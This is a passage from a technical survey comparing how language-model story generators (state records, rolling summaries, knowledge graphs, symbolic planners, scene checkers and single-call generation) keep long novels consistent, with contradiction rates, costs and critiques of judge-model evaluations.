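The rolling-summary system, RollSum, used the same models and outlines as NSTAgent. After each chapter, the model rewrote its summary of the story so far, then wrote the next chapter from the outline and that summary. Wan and Chen used 100 story requests, except at the greatest length, where they used 50. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words.

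| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.69 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent was more consistent at every length. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two systems were equally consistent at 10,000 words, presumably because a strong model can fit most of a short story's important facts into a summary. At 100,000 words, NSTAgent's density was 23% lower. The pattern was the same for just the 50 requests that the researchers tested at every length.

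The result for GPT-5.6 Luna at 100,000 words is less certain when counting types of error, which Wan and Chen consider the more conservative measure. NSTAgent still did better, at 4.89 against 5.77, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. NSTAgent's novels still had many errors. If errors were as frequent throughout the book as in its ending, a density of 7.22 would mean about 72 reported contradictions, although some would be duplicates or false alarms.

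The benefits varied by type of error. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 100,000 words, NSTAgent had less than half as many contradictions about appearance as the summary system and about a quarter as many about names. Wan and Chen suggest this is because character entries store such facts exactly. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent did no better than the summary system on appearance or names. Its advantage there came largely from fewer contradictions about what characters remembered and about numbers such as ages and quantities.

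An unexplained blue thread would count as an abandoned plot element, the type of error that a list of open promises should prevent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the density of these errors at 100,000 words was 0.85 for NSTAgent and 1.18 for the summary. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it was 1.90 and 1.94, so the list made almost no difference. The judge looks for abandoned elements throughout the story, but the researchers divide the count by the length of the ending alone, so the Luna figures mean about two abandoned elements per novel.

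GPT-5.6 Luna's novels also ended with an average of 8.6 promises still open in the record. Some may have been deliberate loose ends, and the model may have fulfilled others without marking them resolved. An editor could check nine promises much faster than she could reread the novel, but Wan and Chen don't report how many were real omissions.

### How errors enter a summary or a record

One of Wan and Chen's examples is a novel about a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so the plot depends on the characters' birth dates. In the summary system's version, Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later gives the year as "approximately 1963", and near the end of the novel she has an exact birthday in February 1963. By then the summary was more than 4,000 words long and had plenty of room for the correct year, but the model could change the year each time it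 rewrote the summary.

In NSTAgent's version, Vale gives her year of birth as 1969, and her character entry was still correct ten chapters later. The model rewrites character entries too, so it could have introduced an error. But each entry is short and covers only one person, which probably makes it easier to copy accurately.

A record can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, a priest's superior is Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane from the fifth chapter on. The model entered Haldane in the record, and later chapters used that name. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the summary system's version.

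NSTAgent doesn't compare new entries with the earlier text. The model could have searched for the bishop's name, but nothing required it to. Neither model averaged more than 2.3 corrections per story at any length. *ConWriter* is stricter, since it updates its record only after a scene passes a set of checks.

The record does make this kind of mistake easier to trace. Because NSTAgent saves a copy of the record after every chapter, an editor who noticed the two names could find the first copy that mentions Haldane. She could then correct the record for future chapters but would still have to fix the chapters that already use the wrong name.

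### How much does the record itself contribute?

NSTAgent can look up earlier passages and RollSum can't, so the record may not explain all of the difference between their results. To test this, Wan and Chen removed one feature at a time from NSTAgent, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 20,000-word stories.

| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Lookups per story |
|---|---|---|
| Full NSTAgent | 8.35 | 31.4 |
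| Without the record | 9.40 | 52.9 |
| Without lookups or corrections | 9.79 | 0 |
| Rolling summary | 10.92 | 0 |

Both features helped, and the differences from the full system were statistically significant. Without the record, the model looked things up much more often but still abandoned more plot elements.

The last two rows give the fairest comparison between a record and a summary, since neither version could look back. The record's density was about 10% lower, or only 3% lower when counting types of error. Wan and Chen don't report whether this difference was significant. More than half of NSTAgent's advantage over the summary disappeared when the model could no longer consult or correct earlier chapters.

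The researchers argue that the record must be the main source of the benefit because GPT-5.6 Luna also improved, although it rarely searched. But Luna opened earlier chapters about 28 times per 100,000-word story, so those lookups may have helped too. The researchers didn't repeat their test of individual features with Luna.

Writing with the record costs about as much as writing with the summary. A 100,000-word novel written with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $1.32 using NSTAgent and $1.39 using RollSum. NSTAgent sent more than three times as much input because it resends the record at every step, but the provider charges about a thirtieth of the normal price for text it has recently processed. Without this discount, NSTAgent's novel would have cost $2.28. Most of RollSum's cost came from output, partly because it wrote a long new summary after each chapter.

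### DOME's knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues' system, DOME, changes the outline as well as the memory. It begins with a rough five-part outline, from the introduction of the characters to the resolution. It divides each part into three detailed entries only after writing the earlier parts, so the entries can build on what the model has invented. If the maid found the thread in the first part, a later part could include a search for the torn garment.

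DOME stores the story in a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each have a subject, an action, an object and a chapter number, such as "maid, finds, silk thread, chapter 3". Before writing a passage, the program retrieves entries that mention the same people or things as the current part of the outline, and a model selects the most relevant. The chapter number helps an auditor trace a fact to its source. But the thread will come up only if the outline mentions something connected to it, whereas NSTAgent shows the model every open promise before every chapter. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the graph leaves out adverbs and modifiers, but in this mystery it would omit that the thread is blue.

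In tests with stories averaging about 7,000 words, 0.56% of the facts conflicted with others when DOME used its graph, compared with 4.52% when it didn't. The version without the graph could refer back only to the last two rounds of its own conversation. The experiment therefore shows that the graph is better than a very short memory, but it did not test whether the graph is better than a summary. The same model both wrote the stories and judged the conflicts.

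Later tests were less favourable to DOME. At 10,000 words, Wan and Chen measured a density of 16.77 for DOME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 11.42 with GPT-5.6 Luna, both far worse than the rolling summary. They used an adapted version of DOME and only 20 story requests. *ConWriter* compared DOME with asking for the whole story at once, across three models and three story lengths, and found that DOME had fewer errors in five of the nine comparisons and more in the other four.

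DOME is also slow. Wang and colleagues report that it takes about 200 model calls and four hours to write a 7,000-word story. Wan and Chen counted about 3,500 calls for a 10,000-word story, at more than four times the cost of NSTAgent. The counts differ so much that the two versions of DOME probably worked quite differently.

### Recording what each character believes

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes NarraWorld, a system that stores the facts of a story separately from the characters' beliefs, as TALE-SPIN did in the 1970s. In the paper's example, Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. If the memory holds only the key's latest location, the model may send Leo straight to the book. NarraWorld also stores Leo's outdated belief, so he checks the drawer first. A mystery depends on this distinction, because the sister must know where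 the necklace is and the detective must not. Each entry in NarraWorld's memory links to the passage it came from.

In 200 stories from ConStory-Bench, NarraWorld had an error density of 0.185, compared with 0.385 for the next-best memory system, Graphiti. The writing model also received an outline and a rolling summary with every memory system, so the result suggests that the design of a record matters even when the model has a summary.

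These densities are far lower than Wan and Chen's, although both papers used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Different models wrote the stories, but the judge's instructions can also have a large effect. In a small test on 10,000-word stories, Wan and Chen nearly tripled the number of reports by marking every chapter for checking. Densities from two papers may therefore not be comparable even with the same judge.

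### Can people steer and audit with the record?

Wan and Chen used no human readers, and nobody edited the record during writing. Every system they tested that wrote chapter by chapter also had an outline, so their results show what a record can add to an outline but not whether it could replace one.

Editing the record alone would not be enough to steer a story. Suppose that after chapter 4 the editor changes the necklace's owner in the record from the sister to the gardener. Chapter 5 would begin with the gardener having the necklace, but chapter 4 would still show the sister taking it, and the outline would still have the detective expose her. The editor would have to change chapter 4 and the outline as well.

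The closest test of an editable record involves ten-page picture books. *StoryState* (Sarkar, Yu et al., 2026) describes a system that stores the characters' appearance, the setting and the contents of each page. When a user asks for a change, the system updates the record and redraws only the affected pages. Edits changed an average of 1.6 pages, compared with 4.5 in a system that worked from prompts alone. Without the record, StoryState changed 4.4 pages. With the record but without selective redrawing, it changed 9.8, so the record reduced side effects only because the program used it to decide which pages to leave unchanged.

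When 100 participants compared the systems for control, they chose StoryState 48% of the time, about as often as the prompt-based system (47%) and far more often than a one-click storybook generator (5%). Even a clear preference might not have applied to novels, where changing one fact can affect many chapters.

*Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant work for auditing. It describes a record designed for answering a writer's questions, such as who knows a secret, when they learned it, and whether the story ever follows up on a setup. The researchers gave the same language model evidence from several memory systems and asked it questions of this kind. The model did significantly better with their record than with Graphiti, and far better than with simpler search. An editor could use such a system to check whether anyone ever explains the blue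 thread. But a model read the evidence in this experiment, so the results don't show that human editors would find more mistakes.

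## Can a planner or checker guarantee anything about the finished text?

A causal-link planner guarantees that its plot is possible, but only under hand-written rules. Several hybrid systems are designed to keep some of that guarantee without the work of writing those rules. A language model supplies knowledge about story elements such as keys, dinners and thefts, and a program checks the logic. The strength of the guarantee depends on which parts the model supplies.

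### Asking a model what each event requires

Ye, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Story Planning*, replaced the planner's library of actions with questions to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. The planner starts from an ending and asks what must be true for it to happen. It has six kinds of question, which for the necklace theft might get these answers:

| Question | Possible answer |
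|---|---|
| What must the sister have? | A key to the jewel case |
| Where must she be? | In the owner's bedroom |
| What state must an object be in? | The jewel case is unlocked |
| How does she manage it? | She copied the owner's key |
| What happened between the characters first? | The owner broke a promise to her |
| Why does she do it? | She lost her savings |

The planner skips questions that don't suit the event. For each remaining requirement, the model proposes an earlier event that would meet it, and that event has requirements of its own. The process stops when no requirements remain. Each step adds a causal link, so an editor can ask why an event is in the story.

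This loses two parts of the old guarantee. The model may leave out a requirement, and Ye and colleagues say they can't ensure its list is complete. The planner also ignores what an event makes false. In the hand-written theft plan, borrowing the key took it away from the owner, which forced the planner to have the sister return it. Ye and colleagues' planner would record that the owner had the key at the start and never update that. They reply that readers fill in such details, since nobody needs to be told that John no longer has an object once Sam has it. That is fair for most stories, but a mystery can depend on who had the key during dinner.

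The researchers generated a plot for each of 50 story titles and asked GPT-3 which earlier event, if any, had made each event possible. GPT-3 identified one for 85.7% of events, compared with 71.4% when GPT-J wrote the plot without the planner and 67.7% to 76.7% for three other systems. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours their planner, which adds events specifically to enable later ones. GPT-3's judgments were also lenient. When the researchers replaced an event with a random one from another story, GPT-3 still identified an earlier event that enabled it 29% of the time. The plots were only about four sentences long. One met every requirement even though John drives to a traffic jam in it so that he can drive safely through it.

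A language model can instead write the formal rules and leave the planning to an ordinary planner. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) does this in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The model's description typically reads well but omits a fact needed to reach the goal, such as a staircase to the bedroom. The planner's failure shows which condition is missing, and the model adds it. This repeats until the planner can solve the problem or the budget runs out. But a solvable problem may not be the one the author had in mind. If the model omitted the requirement that the owner end up with her key, the planner would find a shorter plan for the theft and report success.

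Once the rules are fixed, the guarantee can be extremely strong. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work by Abdulaziz and Lammich, who built a plan checker with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. Other researchers have planners issue a certificate when no plan exists, and a separate program can verify it. With a verified certificate, an editor wouldn't have to trust the planner to know that the gardener can't steal the necklace under the current rules, but she would still have to decide whether those rules describe her house.

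### Can a language model write a valid plot by itself?

A language model could also write the whole plan and have a program check it. Wang and Kreminski (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, tested this with three small story worlds. They described each world's characters, places and possible actions in English and asked a language model for a list of actions leading to a given outcome. A logic solver then checked the list.

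In *Secret Agent*, the hero must collect a few objects, get past some guards and kill a mastermind, and the plan only has to be causally possible. In *Aladdin*, the story Riedl and Young used, every deliberate action must also serve an intention that something earlier in the plan has given the character. In *Western*, a parent steals medicine for a child with a snakebite, and the story's plan must contain a conflict, where one character's plan would undo something that another's relies on. At least one of the clashing actions must not happen. The shortest solutions have 7, 12 and 6 steps, respectively.

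| Valid plans out of 30 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Secret Agent* | 13 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| *Secret Agent*, with the solver's feedback after each action | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| *Aladdin* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| *Western* | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

GPT-3.5 failed every time. Feedback from the solver almost eliminated causal errors, but the researchers didn't try it on the other two worlds.

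Most of o1's failed plans in larger versions of *Aladdin* were causally possible but didn't give characters a motive for everything they did. In one, Aladdin kills the dragon because it threatens him, then takes the magic lamp and casts a spell for no reason the plan establishes. Models often relied on motives that appeared nowhere in the plan, although the prompt told them not to. Riedl and Young's readers filled in missing motives in much the same way.

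These models are old, and a leading model in late 2026 would presumably solve all three original problems reliably. But some of the *valid* plans point to a problem that better models won't remove. The solver didn't enforce the requirements of actions that characters intend but never carry out. In larger versions of *Western*, o1 used this to create conflict by having people merely think about taking the medicine, without anyone travelling to the shop. In the original version, one plan had the parent heal the child by taking the medicine from them, against the child's own plan to use it. The solver was right to accept these plans, because it guarantees only conflict as the researchers defined it. A more capable model might be better at finding such loopholes.

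When the rules already exist, an ordinary planner is also faster. Wang and Kreminski report that Glaive, a newer symbolic planner, solves *Aladdin* in 0.06 seconds and *Western* in 28. Attempts by o1 took about 100 seconds on *Aladdin* and 70 on *Western*, and often failed.

### Checking graphs and outlines

Some systems use weaker checks that need no rules about the story world. PLOTTER, the system in *Planning Beyond Text*, has a language model draw the plot as a graph of events and then revise it. After each revision, a program checks that the graph has no causal loops and that every event lies on a path from the beginning to the ending. It rejects any edit that fails either check. With the default three rounds of revision, 91% of edits pass.

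The two rules are certain to hold, but they guarantee little. The paper overstates the ban on circles by presenting it as ensuring that every event has a valid cause. If the model draws an arrow from "The cook burns the soup" to "The sister takes the necklace", the graph can still pass, because the program checks only where the arrows go. A causal-link planner would reject that link unless burning the soup established a condition that the theft requires.

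After the revisions, a model writes the script from the graph and a running summary, but nothing formally checks the script against the graph. GPT-4.1 compared PLOTTER's scripts for 50 premises with those of other systems. When GPT-4.1 also wrote the scripts, it preferred PLOTTER's narrative to that of the outline-based system DOC 92% of the time and to Dramatron's 74% of the time. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote them, GPT-4.1 narrowly preferred Dramatron's narrative, 52% to 48%. Human judges largely agreed with GPT-4.1. These comparisons don't measure whether a script follows its plan, and a judge can prefer a script that leaves out half its plan. The ablation study removed the model-based critics of theme, character and plot one at a time but did not remove the two formal rules, so the critics may account for most of PLOTTER's advantage.

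FactTrack looks for contradictions inside an outline. As Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FACTTRACK*, explain, it works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each event into facts that hold before it and facts that hold after it.
2. The program gives each fact a period of validity. A fact that begins with one event lasts until a later event replaces it.
3. The program reports a contradiction if a fact left by an earlier event clashes with one that a later event needs while both are valid.
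4. If nothing clashes, the program adds the new facts to its record and ends the periods of any older facts that they replace.

Suppose the sister has the necklace after chapter 4 and the owner is wearing it at the start of chapter 9. FactTrack should report a contradiction. If the detective returns the necklace in chapter 8, the first fact stops being true there and there is no contradiction. A program that compared only chapters 4 and 9 might wrongly report one.

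The arithmetic of the periods is exact, but models supply the facts and judge whether two facts clash. On a test set that GPT-4 had labelled, the judging component found about 60% of the clashes, and about 60% of the clashes it reported were real.

The researchers ran FactTrack on 90 outlines of 39 events each. They first asked people to label the contradictions, but half an hour per outline was too short, some annotators misunderstood the task, and some cheated by using GPT-4. The researchers then had GPT-4 rate each reported pair of events from 1 (no contradiction) to 5. When GPT-4 could see the whole outline, its average rating was 3.13 for the pairs reported by FactTrack running on GPT-4, and 2.86 for those GPT-4 reported by simply reading the outline and listing contradictions. By a rough estimate, 41% of FactTrack's 300 most confident reports were real contradictions, and these made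 up 27% of all the contradictions. The corresponding figures for the simpler method were 15% and 10%.

Tracking periods does not seem critical, although Lyu and colleagues call it that. Without it, the two versions of the average rating fell only from 2.41 to 2.38 and from 2.39 to 2.36. Splitting events into facts made a much larger difference. In a separate test on whole documents, FactTrack caught 63% of the documents with contradictions, but nearly half of its alarms were false. GPT-4o-mini, when asked directly, caught only 6%, but most of its alarms were correct. Newer models would probably improve both methods, but an editor who relied on either at these rates would miss many contradictions.

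### A valid theft in a scene that contradicts it

All these checks stop before the prose. Suppose the formal plan has the sister borrow the owner's key, copy it, return it, go upstairs and take the necklace. A plan checker with a proof of its own correctness confirms that every step is possible. A language model then writes the theft:

> The copied key turned on the second try. She slid the necklace into her sleeve and hurried back down to dinner before the owner could miss the key she had borrowed that morning.

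The scene includes everything the plan requires. The sister is upstairs with her copy, the necklace is in the case, and at the end she has it. But the last clause implies the owner still doesn't have her key, although in the plan the sister has returned it. If the owner uses that key to lock away her earrings in chapter 5, the story contradicts itself even though the plan is still provably valid.

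A proof about a plan doesn't cover the text written from it. To find the mistake in the scene, a person or program has to read the sentence and work out what it implies about the key. Riedl and Young avoided most of this problem by using a simple program to turn each event into plain English. "The sister takes the necklace from the jewel case," for example, contains no claim about the owner's key. Their guarantee therefore came much closer to covering the text, but the text fell far short of a novel. A language model that writes freely adds claims that aren't in the plan, and any of them may conflict with it.

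### ConWriter's checks on each scene

ConWriter tries to close this gap by checking the prose of each scene before accepting it. It first draws up three lists. For the theft, they might be:

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The sister is upstairs and has the copied key; the necklace is in the case |
| Required changes | The sister has the necklace |
| Forbidden changes | Anyone sees her; the owner loses her key |

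The system then works through the scene as follows:

1. It checks that its record of the story supports the preconditions.
2. A language model writes the scene.
3. The system counts the violations. These include contradicted preconditions, missing required changes, forbidden changes that happened anyway, and broader errors in the timeline, characters, facts, common sense or style.
4. If there are none, it accepts the scene and updates the record. Otherwise, the model rewrites only the offending sentences and the system checks again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
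5. If the scene still fails, the system rejects it and leaves the record unchanged. In the published procedure it then moves on to the next scene, so the story could end up without its theft.

A monitor also looks for sentences the model seemed uncertain about, so that they get a closer check. It can't reject a scene by itself. When the model's probabilities aren't available, it uses word variety and punctuation density instead, which seem rather weak evidence of a plot hole.

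The third step is the one that matters for the key. *ConWriter* writes this step in logical notation, which treats a scene as either satisfying a condition or not. Because the scene is in English, the system has to interpret it to decide, and it can get that wrong. If it catches the implication of "could miss the key", it can repair the sentence. Otherwise the scene passes, and the formal notation adds no protection. The paper omits its detailed prompts, so this step is hard for outsiders to assess.

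The experiments used ConStory-Bench and its standard judge, o4-mini. To save money, the researchers used only the first five requests from each of the benchmark's four tasks, which gave 20 stories for each model and length. The table shows consistency error density for stories that had to reach a minimum length.

| Minimum words | Qwen3.5-Plus, direct | Qwen3.5-Plus, ConWriter | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ConWriter | GPT-5.4-nano, direct | GPT-5.4-nano, ConWriter |
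|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.07 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 12,000 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

ConWriter's average error density was never higher than direct writing's, and was usually much lower. But these averages are based on few errors. For GPT-5.4-nano at 12,000 words, the paper reports a 59% reduction. Calculating from the densities and story lengths, this means two detected errors in 20 stories with direct writing and one with ConWriter. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words is more robust, with roughly ten errors for direct writing and one for ConWriter.

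GPT-5.4-nano had no detected errors at 3,000 words, so ConWriter had nothing to improve. In four single-task comparisons, direct writing had no detected errors and ConWriter had some. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote five stories of at least 6,000 words from minimal setups without a detected error, while ConWriter's five contained one. With five stories per task, these differences could easily be due to chance, as could many of those in ConWriter's favour.

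With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words, removing the scene checks, the uncertainty monitor or the changing part of the record raised the density from 0.13 to between 0.55 and 0.75. The stripped-down versions also wrote stories about twice as long, which complicates the comparison. On the one task for which the paper reports token use, ConWriter processed 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct writing.

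The checks can also hinder a strong model. GPT-5 worked with ConWriter at 3,000 words but not reliably at 6,000 or 12,000. After repeated corrections, it sometimes failed to fix the reported errors, or fixed them but missed the required length.

### Errors that the judge misses

A density of zero means that o4-mini found no errors. In Li and colleagues' test, o4-mini missed 45% of the planted contradictions, although 88% of the errors it reported were real. If it misses natural errors at the same rate, and each independently, a set of 20 stories with three errors in total would have a 9% chance of scoring zero. Subtle errors are presumably harder to find than the average planted one.

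Judges have particular trouble when a contradiction depends on inference. *Finding Flawed Fictions* created plot holes by reversing facts from early in stories, had people confirm them, and then asked models whether each story contained a plot hole. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all the models did little better than chance, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones should do much better. Wan and Chen's newer judge did very well, but it was tested on explicit contradictions, and the clause about the key isn't one.

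A second judge should remove false alarms, but it can't recover a conflict that the first judge missed. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, the second judge re-examines every conflict that the first one reports and confirms it only if there is stronger evidence. It might also discard a real conflict, because it is instructed to overturn a report that depends only on a missing connecting detail. For example, the scene doesn't explicitly mention that the owner's key is still missing, so a strict judge might dismiss that conflict.

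## What is lost and gained when a model writes without a required plan?

The simplest way to get a 10,000-word mystery is to ask a model for one. This avoids the extra model calls that outlines, records and scene checks need, and a strong model may not need much help at that length. Until a few years ago, though, models stopped after about 2,000 words.

### How models learned to write longer texts

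In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, and all of them reached their limit at around 2,000. The models could read much longer texts, so the researchers suspected fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on sample requests and answers. They fine-tuned three versions of one model, leaving out answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. The longest texts these versions could write were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, so the limit depended on the longest answers in the fine-tuning data.

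The researchers used plans to make longer training examples. For each of 6,000 requests, GPT-4o planned the paragraphs of a response, giving each a main point and a word count, then wrote them in order while seeing the earlier ones. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the finished texts, without the plans. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, a model with nine billion parameters scored 80 out of 100 for matching the requested length, compared with 0 without the new examples. It could also write more than 10,000 words in one pass.

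This is a qualified success for end-to-end generation, because the model needs no plan when it writes but learned to write at length from thousands of texts that followed one.

### Does it help to plan first?

Bai and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out its plan before the text, and they removed the plan before scoring. Writing out the plan made almost no difference to the scores. They suggest that the model had already internalised the planning by learning from planned texts, but they didn't test this.

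Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used no planned examples at first. They relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to each request and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer received separate scores for length, writing quality and format. The format score included a penalty for repetition, because a model can easily reach a target length by writing nearly the same paragraph again. Training compared each score with those of other answers to the same request:

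advantage = (this answer's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

It then averaged the three advantages, so that no score dominated just because its numbers were larger.

One version of the model had to answer directly, while another had to think first, with instructions to brainstorm, outline and criticise its own ideas. The table compares the results from both papers.

| Model and measure | Text only | Plan or thinking first |
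|---|---|---|
| LongWriter, length (0 to 100) | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| LongWriter, quality (0 to 100) | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| LongWriter-Zero, WritingBench (1 to 10) | 8.04 | 8.12 |
| LongWriter-Zero, Arena-Write (Elo rating) | 668 | 1221 |

The Elo ratings in the last row, which summarise head-to-head comparisons, differ by 553 points. A gap that large would normally mean that the higher-rated model wins about 96% of the time. But on WritingBench, where a judge scores each text by itself, thinking first added only 0.08 points.

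Head-to-head comparisons can detect small but consistent differences that absolute scores miss. However, Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B both as the Arena-Write judge and as the base for their training quality score. The thinking version reached a higher quality score during training, so any bias shared by the scorer and the judge could exaggerate its lead. The only human comparisons were between rival models and the final model, which had extra training on books and other long texts.

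Thinking probably helped, though by less than the full Elo gap. It may have helped more here than in LongWriter because reinforcement learning rewards thoughts that lead to better texts, while fine-tuning only teaches a model to imitate a plan and then a text. The thinking grew longer during training and then levelled off. Wu and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point the model was drafting whole paragraphs in advance, which used up space without improving the result.

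This kind of thinking gives an editor little control. The model goes straight from its notes to the text, so she can't correct the thief in between.

### Unstable length

A model that can write 10,000 words may not do so every time. In tests of texts with up to 500 sections, He and colleagues gave each model the same request five times. At worst, the standard deviation of a LongWriter model's output length was 103% of the average. Five drafts of 1,000, 1,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 9,000 words would vary about that much.

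Consistent lengths aren't necessarily good either. Asked for a story in 100 sections, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote drafts that varied in length by only 2% but averaged just 176 words and two sections. GPT-4o mini's drafts varied by 34% and averaged 959 words and seven sections. He and colleagues' remedy, which pushes the model to begin the next section, reduced their starting model's length variation by 69%.

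Newer models do better but still miss the requested length. Wan and Chen asked for stories of 10,000 words in a single call and accepted any within 20% of that length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 21% of first attempts and GPT-5.6 Luna on 74%. On average, an accepted story took 1.9 calls with DeepSeek and 1.3 with Luna.

Unstable length also makes steering harder to judge. If an editor changes one sentence of her request and the next story is half as long, she can't tell whether her change caused the difference.

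### One call against four planned systems

Wan and Chen compared these one-call stories with stories from four systems that plan. NSTAgent, which keeps a state record, and the rolling-summary system both wrote chapter by chapter from the same outline. DOME develops its outline as it writes. StoryWriter uses several agents to plan events, break them into smaller ones and write them. A judge model rated each story from 1 to 10 on five criteria tailored to the request. Contradictions are counted per 10,000 words, and costs are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

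| System | Luna, quality | Luna, contradictions | DeepSeek, quality | DeepSeek, contradictions | Cost per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 9.23 | 7.96 | 8.71 | 9.29 | $0.02 |
| NSTAgent | 9.26 | 6.83 | 9.00 | 6.39 | $0.17 |
| Rolling summary | 9.23 | 6.65 | 8.95 | 9.17 | $0.19 |
| StoryWriter | 8.41 | 7.68 | 7.35 | 11.80 | $0.07 |
| DOME | 6.95 | 11.42 | 4.87 | 16.77 | $0.76 |

With Luna, one call produced stories that the judge rated as highly as the best planned ones, and much more highly than those from DOME and StoryWriter. An elaborate planning system can evidently make a good model's writing worse. (The DOME result is less certain, because it comes from a different and much smaller set of requests.)

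The one-call stories had 17% more contradictions than NSTAgent's with Luna and 45% more with DeepSeek, and both differences were statistically significant. But the Luna difference was not significant when Wan and Chen counted types of error instead of individual contradictions. With DeepSeek, the rolling-summary system had almost as many contradictions as a single call, even though it used an outline and cost about eight times as much.

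Luna also made different kinds of errors. In one call, it made about twice as many mistakes as NSTAgent about quantities and durations, but it had fewer contradictions about names and appearance, fewer shifts in style, and fewer abandoned plot elements (0.71 against 1.02). These differences are small and Wan and Chen didn't test them separately, but they are plausible because a model writing in one call has all its earlier text in context, while NSTAgent has to look up earlier chapters. For the necklace mystery, a single call might be at least as likely as NSTAgent to explain the blue thread.

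This comparison favours the single call in one respect, because Wan and Chen scored only stories of acceptable length. The many failed attempts therefore affect the cost but not the quality scores. The judge's scores were also close to the maximum, which makes it hard to show that one system is better.

The experiment also does not show that planning is unnecessary. Both models used their default reasoning mode, so they may have made unseen plans before writing. DeepSeek produced an average of 32,500 tokens per accepted story, including its reasoning, over about two calls. Two complete drafts would need roughly 25,000, leaving about 7,500, which is enough for a detailed outline. The experiment therefore compares plans that a system requires with whatever planning a model does on its own.

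The result may not extend to longer stories either. Wan and Chen didn't try generating stories longer than 10,000 words in a single call, because their limit of 32,768 output tokens had to cover the reasoning as well as the story. A 20,000-word story would barely fit within that limit.

### Better outlines, but not better texts

If required outlines improve texts, systems with better outlines should usually write better texts. Song tested this in August 2026 with seven systems, four of which had an outline stage. The other three were a plain single call, a single call with an instruction to think step by step, and a system that revised its own text twice. A model scored an outline from each system, then scored the finished texts on two scales.

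| System | Outline (out of 5) | Text, HANNA scale (out of 10) | Text, WriteJudge scale (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | 4.36 | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| CogWriter | 3.65 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| DOME | 3.59 | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| StoryWriter | 3.55 | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| Self-revision | 3.03 | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| One call, step by step | 2.95 | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| One call | 2.76 | 6.07 | 6.70 |

The plain single call ranked last for outlines, but second and first for texts. SuperWriter did well at both, so a good outline was compatible with a good text but didn't guarantee one.

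The study has serious weaknesses besides using the same model as writer and judge. The text scores come from only six writing samples, and scores for the same system typically varied by one or two points, more than most of the gaps between systems. Song also altered the planned systems, for example by turning off SuperWriter's refinement stage and leaving out StoryWriter's writing agent. Finally, the systems started by turning existing texts into outlines, whereas most were built to start from a request.

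The outline scores are doubtful because the table above ranks CogWriter's outlines second, while an appendix to the same paper ranks them last. The study can't show that single calls are better. At most, it adds a little to Wan and Chen's evidence that an outline stage doesn't automatically improve the text.

### How to steer without a plan

An editor who wants the gardener to be the thief can say so in a detailed prompt, add her requirements in stages, or ask for changes to a finished draft.

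An editor can give the model everything it needs in a detailed prompt, but if that prompt specifies the thief, the clues and the chapter for each, she has in effect written an outline herself. She keeps the control an outline offers but gives up the chance to see how the model would fill the gaps.

*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small open-weight models on 160 short-story tasks. Each model received a task either all at once or in five to nine messages, and wrote a response after each message. In one task, the first message asked for a story about an android who maintains a spaceship, and only the last added that she finds a room full of sleeping children. A judge model scored only the final version.

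| | Complete prompt | Staged instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 85% | 74% |
| Structure and coherence (1 to 5) | 3.23 | 2.76 |

To combine the two measures, the researchers first put structure on a scale from 0 to 1:

combined score = share of requirements met × (structure − 1) ÷ 4

Multiplying the scores means that a story must both follow the request and be well organised to score well. With staged instructions, models kept 71% of the combined score they had achieved with complete prompts. Gemma 4 12B kept 88%, while Granite 4 H Tiny kept 45%.

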